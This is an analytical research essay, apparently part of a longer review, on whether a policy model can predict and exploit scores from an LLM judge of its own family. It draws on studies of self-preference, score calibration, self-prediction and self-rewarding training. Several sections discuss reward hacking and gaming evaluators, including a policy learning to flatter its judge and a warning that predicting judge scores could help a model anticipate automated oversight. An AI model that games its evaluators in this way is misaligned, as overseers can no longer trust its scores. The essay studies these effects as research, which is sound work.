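A Gemma policy competing against a Yi model is likely to get somewhat more support from a Gemma judge than from a Llama judge. But this family preference alone isn't enough to determine which of its own drafts the policy should submit.

Using token probabilities, Awuni and colleagues found that judges tended to favour the answer they could predict more easily, even after adjusting for family. An advantage of one standard deviation in predictability raised an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 54%. If the same holds for two drafts by one author, a related judge should lean slightly towards the draft it can predict more easily.

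The policy has no access to the judge's probabilities and would have to rely on its own. This works only if the drafts that are most predictable under the policy are also the most predictable under the judge. Low average perplexity within a family doesn't guarantee that. A judge could assign low perplexity to all its sibling's drafts and still rank them differently, because the ranking depends on differences in wording that are much finer than house style.

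## How well a model can predict a judge's scores for its own answers

Being from the same family as the judge matters only if it helps a policy predict the judge's scores better than it could predict those of any competent judge. This section therefore starts with how well models predict the scores of unrelated judges.

### Predicting an unrelated judge

Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Base answer a prompt and then predict five scores for its answer. The judge, GPT-5.4, saw the answer without the prediction and scored it from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers measured the closeness of the predictions with a formula they call calibration:

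$$c = \left(1 - \frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{a=1}^{5} |s_a - j_a|\right)^2$$

Here $s_a$ is the model's prediction for quality *a* and $j_a$ is the judge's score. A perfect prediction gives a calibration of 1. In one example, the model wrongly described the AK-47 as a bullpup rifle (one with its magazine behind the trigger). It predicted scores of 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2, and the judge, GPT-5.4, gave 2, 1, 8, 4 and 4. The average error is 3.4 points, so calibration is about 0.39.

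The table shows average calibration before and after the researchers trained the model to predict GPT-5.4's scores. They didn't use Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in training. The first column of figures shows the average score GPT-5.4 gave the untrained model's answers for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, converted to the 0–9 scale.

| Benchmark | Average score | GPT-5.4 | Claude | Gemini |
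|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 7.1 | 0.70 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| HelpSteer2 | 5.8 | 0.63 → 0.73 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.65 → 0.71 |
| Arena-Hard | 5.1 | 0.52 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.55 | 0.52 → 0.61 |
| WildBench | 5.0 | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.52 → 0.62 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability to predict a judge is largely present before training, and that training only has to bring it out.

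#### Would a constant guess do as well?

A forecaster that ignores the answer and always predicts the judge's usual score can also have high calibration. If the judge used every score from 0 to 9 equally often, a constant guess of 5 would miss by 2.5 points on average, for a calibration of about 0.52. That matches the untrained model's result on Arena-Hard and slightly beats its result on WildBench. Zhang and colleagues don't report this baseline, but they say that judges mostly give middling scores to open-ended answers, which makes a constant guess more accurate. If it missed by 1.5 points on average, its calibration would be about 0.69.

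They point out that under a linear formula a model could collect most of the reward by predicting near the judge's mean, so they square the result to penalise large errors more. But squaring makes each additional point of error matter less as the error grows. The first point of average error lowers calibration by 0.21, while the fifth lowers it by only 0.11. An unsure model therefore still has good reason to guess the most common score.

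The untrained model may have been doing something close to this. Its calibration with GPT-5.4 is highest on the benchmark where GPT-5.4 gives the highest scores, and falls as those scores fall, as it would if the model usually predicted an 8. It also made the same five predictions in both of the paper's worked examples, the rifle question and one about a crashing flashcard program. Two examples are weak evidence. A better test would be to pair each answer with the prediction for a different answer, which would show how much of the calibration depends on the answer.

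The researchers also found that the judge's score was among the model's five most probable digits 77% of the time on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for five digits picked at random. A fixed habit could also produce this result, because if most scores lie between 4 and 8, a model that always favours those digits will easily beat 50%.

A second model, Llama-3-8B-Base, started with a lower calibration of 0.38 on Arena-Hard and 0.37 on WildBench. Random digits would score about 0.40 against a judge that used every score equally often. But a model with low calibration may still predict which of its answers the judge will score higher. For example, a model that always predicts exactly two points too high has a calibration of only 0.60 but ranks its answers perfectly. Calibration doesn't measure this ranking, which is what matters for choosing between drafts.

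#### What the model learned in training

The training alternated between two phases. In the first, the model earned a reward for good answers (weighted 0.7) and accurate predictions (0.3). In the second, the researchers replaced its predictions with the judge's real scores and trained it on those digits alone. They used only 160 prompts, but the model answered each one eight times per round for 15 rounds, so the judge may have scored as many as 19,200 answers.

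Little of the gain seems to come from the model learning to write answers whose scores are easy to guess, though the reward for accurate predictions could have taught it to do so. When the researchers dropped the reward phase's updates and kept only the training on the judge's scores, the answers got worse, but calibration still reached 0.61 on Arena-Hard and 0.60 on WildBench.

After the full training, the model was well calibrated for low, middling and high scores. It couldn't have achieved this by always guessing the same score, so it had learned to distinguish at least some cases that the judge scores differently. It may have learned which questions it answers badly, which would help it decide when to pass one to a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether it could rank several of its own answers to the same question.

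The gains from training with GPT-5.4 as the judge carried over to the other two judges, and the researchers take this as evidence of a notion of quality that isn't tied to one judge. But the untrained model was overconfident, so part of the gain may come simply from learning to predict lower scores, which would help with any judge stricter than the model had assumed. Claude was the strictest of the three, and the improvement was larger with Claude than with GPT-5.4 on three of the four benchmarks.

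Before training, the model predicted Gemini's scores better than GPT-5.4's on three of the four benchmarks, probably because Gemini's scores were higher and so closer to the model's inflated forecasts. A lenient judge from the model's own family would seem easy to predict for the same reason, so comparing judges without accounting for leniency would be misleading.

### Predicting a judge that is the same model

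In one of the pairings in *RPRA*, the same model is both policy and judge, although the researchers weren't studying family relations. Llama 3.3 70B graded answers from eleven models, including its own, as "great", "ok" or "bad". Each model predicted the grade its answer would get from the question alone. The researchers then gave each model a "report card" listing its most common grade on each of five datasets, and asked it to predict again.

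The report card raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by 0.59 on medical questions and by 0.67 on factual ones. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so without the card the model was right at most 41% of the time on the medical questions and 33% on the factual ones. Guessing among the three grades would give 33%. As the judge, the model most often graded its own answers "great" on both datasets, but without the card it did not predict that this would be its usual grade.

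The card helped a smaller relative, Llama 3.2 1B, even more. It raised the model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 0.91, so without the card the model had been wrong about its grade at least 91% of the time. Its grade was usually "bad", and it had mostly lacked the information that it is poor at mathematics. The researchers also fine-tuned four small models on the judge's grades, which raised accuracy by an average of 0.52 for Llama 3.2 1B but only 0.07 for the larger Llama 3.1 8B. They note that prediction was much stronger in the smaller models, whose grades were more concentrated. A constant guess works best when grades are concentrated.

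This is fairly strong evidence against an automatic ability to forecast a same-model judge, but it doesn't test the four-step argument. The prompt mentioned only "a judge", so the policy had no reason to expect the judge to share its standards. The judge also compared all eleven answers side by side, with reference answers where the dataset included them, and the policy had to make its prediction before writing its answer.

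Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often predicted the judge's scores better than other models did. Several of them were unrelated to the judge, so general ability may matter more than family here. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS 120B as the judge to check that their findings generalise. If the Llama policies predicted the Llama judge's scores better than the GPT-OSS judge's, and unrelated policies did not, that would be a first sign of a family effect, but the researchers did not set out to make this comparison.

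### Predicting one's own behaviour

When a model predicts the scores of a judge that is the same model, it is predicting its own response to the judge's prompt. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own responses better than other models can. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its reply to a given prompt would be, or whether its reply would favour the short-term option. The model had to answer without writing out the reply first.

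Before fine-tuning, the models predicted behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common one. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

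GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behavior levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its own reply internally and then identifies the requested property, while an outside model has to infer the reply from patterns in the examples.

The simulation may also cover replies that the model would give only some of the time. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it predicted itself perfectly, it would give "a" a 70% chance of being the second character. On a task like this, training in self-prediction cut Llama's average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training on another model's behaviour cut it only to 21.3. This kind of forecast would suit a judge whose score varies between two values.

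The advantage disappeared when models had to predict something about a longer response. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the length of their own response. A judge that reasons for a page before giving its score may be just as hard to simulate. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether a question such as "Are you sure?" would make it change its answer. It was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time.

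A bare verdict of "1" or "2" is short enough for the proposed mechanism to work. But if the judge is the same model as the policy, it is easier for the policy to run the judge's prompt on its own draft and read the verdict.

The results are less informative about models from the same family. Some of the pairs came from one family, since GPT-4o, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 all took part, and the models still predicted themselves better than others did (by only 0.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5). A model's advantage at predicting itself therefore doesn't automatically extend to its relatives. The four-step argument requires relatives to predict a model better than unrelated models do, but Binder and colleagues designed their study to compare a model's predictions of itself with all other models' predictions of it.

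In a further experiment, researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without any new training in self-prediction, GPT-4o's predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the forecasts depend on the model's current state. That would be a drawback if the judge were the same model with its original weights, because as training changed the policy, its forecasts would reflect its new behaviour and match the judge less well.

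It isn't clear how far newer models have improved. Lindsey's 2026 experiments with Claude found some ability to introspect, but a very unreliable one.

### Whether a model's writing agrees with its judging

The tacit version of the argument assumes that a model rates highly what it tends to write. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared two preferences within a single model and found almost no agreement between them.

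They worked with Mistral-7B, a small open model, in a scheme where the model writes several answers, scores them itself and then trains on its own verdicts. The training method, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. One can therefore read a preference off the trained model's probabilities:

$$r = \beta\left(\log p_{\text{trained}} - \log p_{\text{reference}}\right) + \text{constant}$$

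Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ is the probability that the trained model gives to an answer, $p_{\text{reference}}$ is the probability that a reference model gives to the same answer, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The constant is the same for all answers to a prompt. An answer has a high *r* if the trained model gives it much more probability than the reference model does.

The researchers compared the answer this preference picked with the one the model chose when prompted as a judge. Over three rounds of training, the two choices differed on 49.5% to 52.5% of new pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Even on pairs from the latest training data, the choices differed 48% to 50% of the time.

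The result for the training pairs is more surprising. According to Zhou, Guo and colleagues, *r* on those pairs usually stays close to the training labels, which came from the model's own judgments one round earlier. The judge's new judgments must therefore have differed from its earlier ones nearly half the time. They suggest that the judge had improved and was correcting old mistakes. But the same pattern would appear if the judge's scores for similar answers were mostly noise, and no policy could predict those scores from its own preferences, however closely related the policy and judge were.

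This doesn't refute the familiarity view, because *r* measures how much training raised an answer's log-probability, while familiarity depends on the log-probability itself. Suppose the trained model gives answer A a log-probability of −20 and answer B −30, while the reference model gives them −21 and −35. A is much more probable under the trained model, but *r* is higher for B because training raised B's log-probability by 5 and A's by only 1. A judge that prefers familiar text would therefore choose A, the answer with the lower *r*.

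Training can also create the agreement. The researchers added a penalty for disagreement and trained the model further only on pairs where the two preferences matched. This improved the model's judging and raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval by 14%. A developer who did this only to get a better model would also strengthen the link that the tacit version depends on.

### How much the judge's family improves one forecast

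In the four-family study, answers received average support of 55.1% from judges in their own family and 48.3% from other judges. The calculation below, which is not from the study, treats these figures as chances of winning a single contest. This is a simplification because support counts reversed verdicts as ties.

Suppose the judge is equally likely to be a relative or a stranger. A policy that can't tell which has a 51.7% chance of winning, so it should always predict a win, and it will be right 51.7% of the time. If it learns the judge's family, it should predict a win with a relative, which is right 55.1% of the time, and a loss with a stranger, which is right 51.7% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

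$$\frac{0.551 + 0.517}{2} = 0.534$$

Knowing the judge's family therefore raises the policy's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, or about one more correct forecast in every 59. If the policy gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no forecasts, its average squared error falls from 0.2497 to 0.2486, a reduction of less than half a percent. Knowing the order of the answers would help it far more, since Awuni and colleagues report that their judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time.

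On pairs where the verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped, the family lift was 21.1 points. The same calculation gives an accuracy of about 61% on these pairs, if support is above one half within the family and below one half outside it. But a policy cannot tell beforehand which verdicts will be stable.

The same preference barely helps predict a single verdict, but it is much more useful for predicting a total. Over 1,000 contests of this kind, the policy could expect 551 wins with judges from its own family and 483 with others, while chance would typically move either total by only about 16. Awuni and colleagues compare their average lift of 6.7 points with the gaps between neighbouring models in a top ten from AlpacaEval. The lift is larger than eight of the nine gaps, and the median gap is 1.09 points, so a judge's family could decide a model's place on a leaderboard.

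### When a bonus for the policy's own text cancels out

A second calculation, also not from any study, concerns the choice between a policy's own drafts. Suppose the judge's score for draft *i* is

$$s_i = q_i + b + k f_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the draft's quality and *b* is a fixed bonus for text by this policy. The last term depends on familiarity: $f_i$ is the negative logarithm of the draft's perplexity under the judge, so that easier text has a higher value, and *k* is the number of points the judge adds per unit. The difference between two drafts is

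$$s_1 - s_2 = (q_1 - q_2) + k(f_1 - f_2)$$

The fixed bonus cancels out, as it does in pairwise training. It also cancels under GRPO, the algorithm Zhang and colleagues used, which compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. The self-preference figures in *Play Favorites* are fixed bonuses, so they can help correct a leaderboard but can't help a policy choose which draft to submit.

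The familiarity term remains, and it gives the more familiar draft an advantage. For example, if *k* = 1 and two drafts have qualities of 7.0 and 7.4 and perplexities of 2 and 4, the first draft gains 0.69 points relative to the second and wins by 0.29, although it is worse. A policy that predicted quality perfectly would get this verdict wrong unless it also allowed for familiarity.

Those perplexities are about as far apart as the averages for related and unrelated models in the four-family study. Drafts that one policy writes for the same prompt are likely to be much closer. With perplexities of 2.0 and 2.2, the advantage is only 0.1 points, and the better draft still wins. Familiarity would then mostly affect choices between drafts of nearly equal quality, where a wrong choice does little harm. The harm could be greater in training, because the same small advantage recurs over thousands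 of comparisons.

### Training can please a judge without any prediction

A policy that scores well with a judge need not have predicted anything. Suppose a policy starts each answer either with a compliment to the user or with the substance, and the judge gives compliments one extra point. Let *p* be the probability of a compliment and $\theta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the average update is

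$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{compliment}} - r_{\text{substance}})$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and *r* is the reward. Starting from *p* = 0.5 with $\eta = 1$, ten updates raise the probability of a compliment to about 87%. No term in the equation represents a forecast. The policy only does more of what earned a reward.

A policy that has only acquired a habit of giving compliments behaves the same as one that predicts what its judge will score highly, until the judge changes. If the new judge marks compliments down, the first policy will keep giving them until new rewards weaken the habit, while the second could stop as soon as it learned how the new judge scores them. Højmark and colleagues relied on this difference when they planted beliefs about the grader in models and checked whether the models' behaviour changed to match.

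A policy can get high scores from a judge that has never scored it before. *Preference Leakage* examines "student" models trained on another model's text, where the judge is the same model as that writer, is related to it by inheritance or belongs to its family. It finds that judges favour their related students. A student trained on a GPT model's answers might do well with a GPT judge because it writes in a style that judge scores highly, even if it has no information about which model the judge is. High scores from a related judge are therefore poor evidence that a policy can predict that judge's scores.

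Zhang and colleagues warn that explicitly training a model to predict a judge's scores, as in the Qwen experiment, could help it anticipate automated oversight and game its evaluator.

### Repeated revision by a writer and a judge

Shared preferences could do more harm when a model revises its work repeatedly, because each draft responds to the last verdict. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studies this kind of loop in essay editing. One language model, the author, rewrites a human's essay, then another, the judge, returns scores, criticism and suggestions for the author's next revision. The researchers give both models the same criteria and don't tell either that the other is a language model. Human readers score the essays separately.

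The human scores make it possible to detect *reward hacking*, which here means that the judge's scores rise without a matching improvement in the essay. This can happen even if the author can't predict the judge's scores, because the judge gives feedback on what to change after every draft. An author with preferences similar to the judge's may also be less likely to ignore a bad suggestion. This resembles the danger Panickssery and colleagues described, in which a policy and a similar judge both pursue the same flawed version of the goal.

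However, a gap between the judge's scores and human scores can also arise just from keeping the version the judge scores highest. Suppose an essay goes through five versions of equal quality, the judge's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of half a point, and someone keeps the version with the highest score. That version's score will be about 0.6 points too high on average, because it is the one with the most favorable error. This would happen with a judge from any model family.

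Two controls would separate these causes. Having the same judge score the answers again, independently, would remove most of the lucky error but not a shared blind spot. If models in the same family share the blind spot, replacing the judge with an equally competent one from another family should then shrink the remaining gap.

### An experiment that would test the whole argument

No published experiment appears to have tested all four steps together. Such a test would need at least two model families, A and B, each with a policy and a judge, and the two judges should be about equally competent. For every prompt, each policy would write eight drafts and rate them as if it were the judge. Both judges would then score all the drafts.

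Let $\rho_{PJ}$ be the rank correlation between policy *P*'s ratings and judge *J*'s scores among the drafts for one prompt, averaged over all prompts. Comparing drafts only within a prompt removes any success that comes from the policy's usual score, the difficulty of the question or a fixed bonus. The gain from a family relation is

$$G = \frac{(\rho_{AA} - \rho_{AB}) - (\rho_{BA} - \rho_{BB})}{2}$$

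The subtraction matters because some judges are easier for everyone to predict. Take these invented correlations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Policy B | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Policy A predicts its own family's judge, judge A, better than judge B by 0.08. Policy B also predicts judge A better, by 0.06, so little of policy A's advantage is a family effect, and *G* is only 0.01.

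This measures the tacit version. To measure the explicit version, the researchers would tell each policy which family the judge comes from, sometimes falsely, and ask it to forecast the judge's scores. If the forecasts changed with the stated family and were more accurate when the statement was true, the policy would be using information about the judge.

The three views of self-preference predict different results. If the familiarity view is right, *G* should disappear once the analysis adjusts for how easily the judge predicts each draft. If the measurement view is right, *G* should come mostly from questions where the policy and the related judge make the same mistake, and disappear among drafts that reach the same final answer. The recognition view needs a further test with a same-model judge, in which the policy would write some drafts in its usual voice and others as a character it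 doesn't recognise as itself. If this view is right, the judge should favour the drafts in the usual voice even when both kinds are equally good and equally easy to predict.

The experiment would need roughly 3,000 prompts to detect a *G* of 0.02, because with weak correlations and eight drafts per prompt, chance alone gives each prompt's correlation a standard deviation of about 0.38. The two judges would have to give 96,000 scores in total, about five times as many as the Qwen training run may have used.
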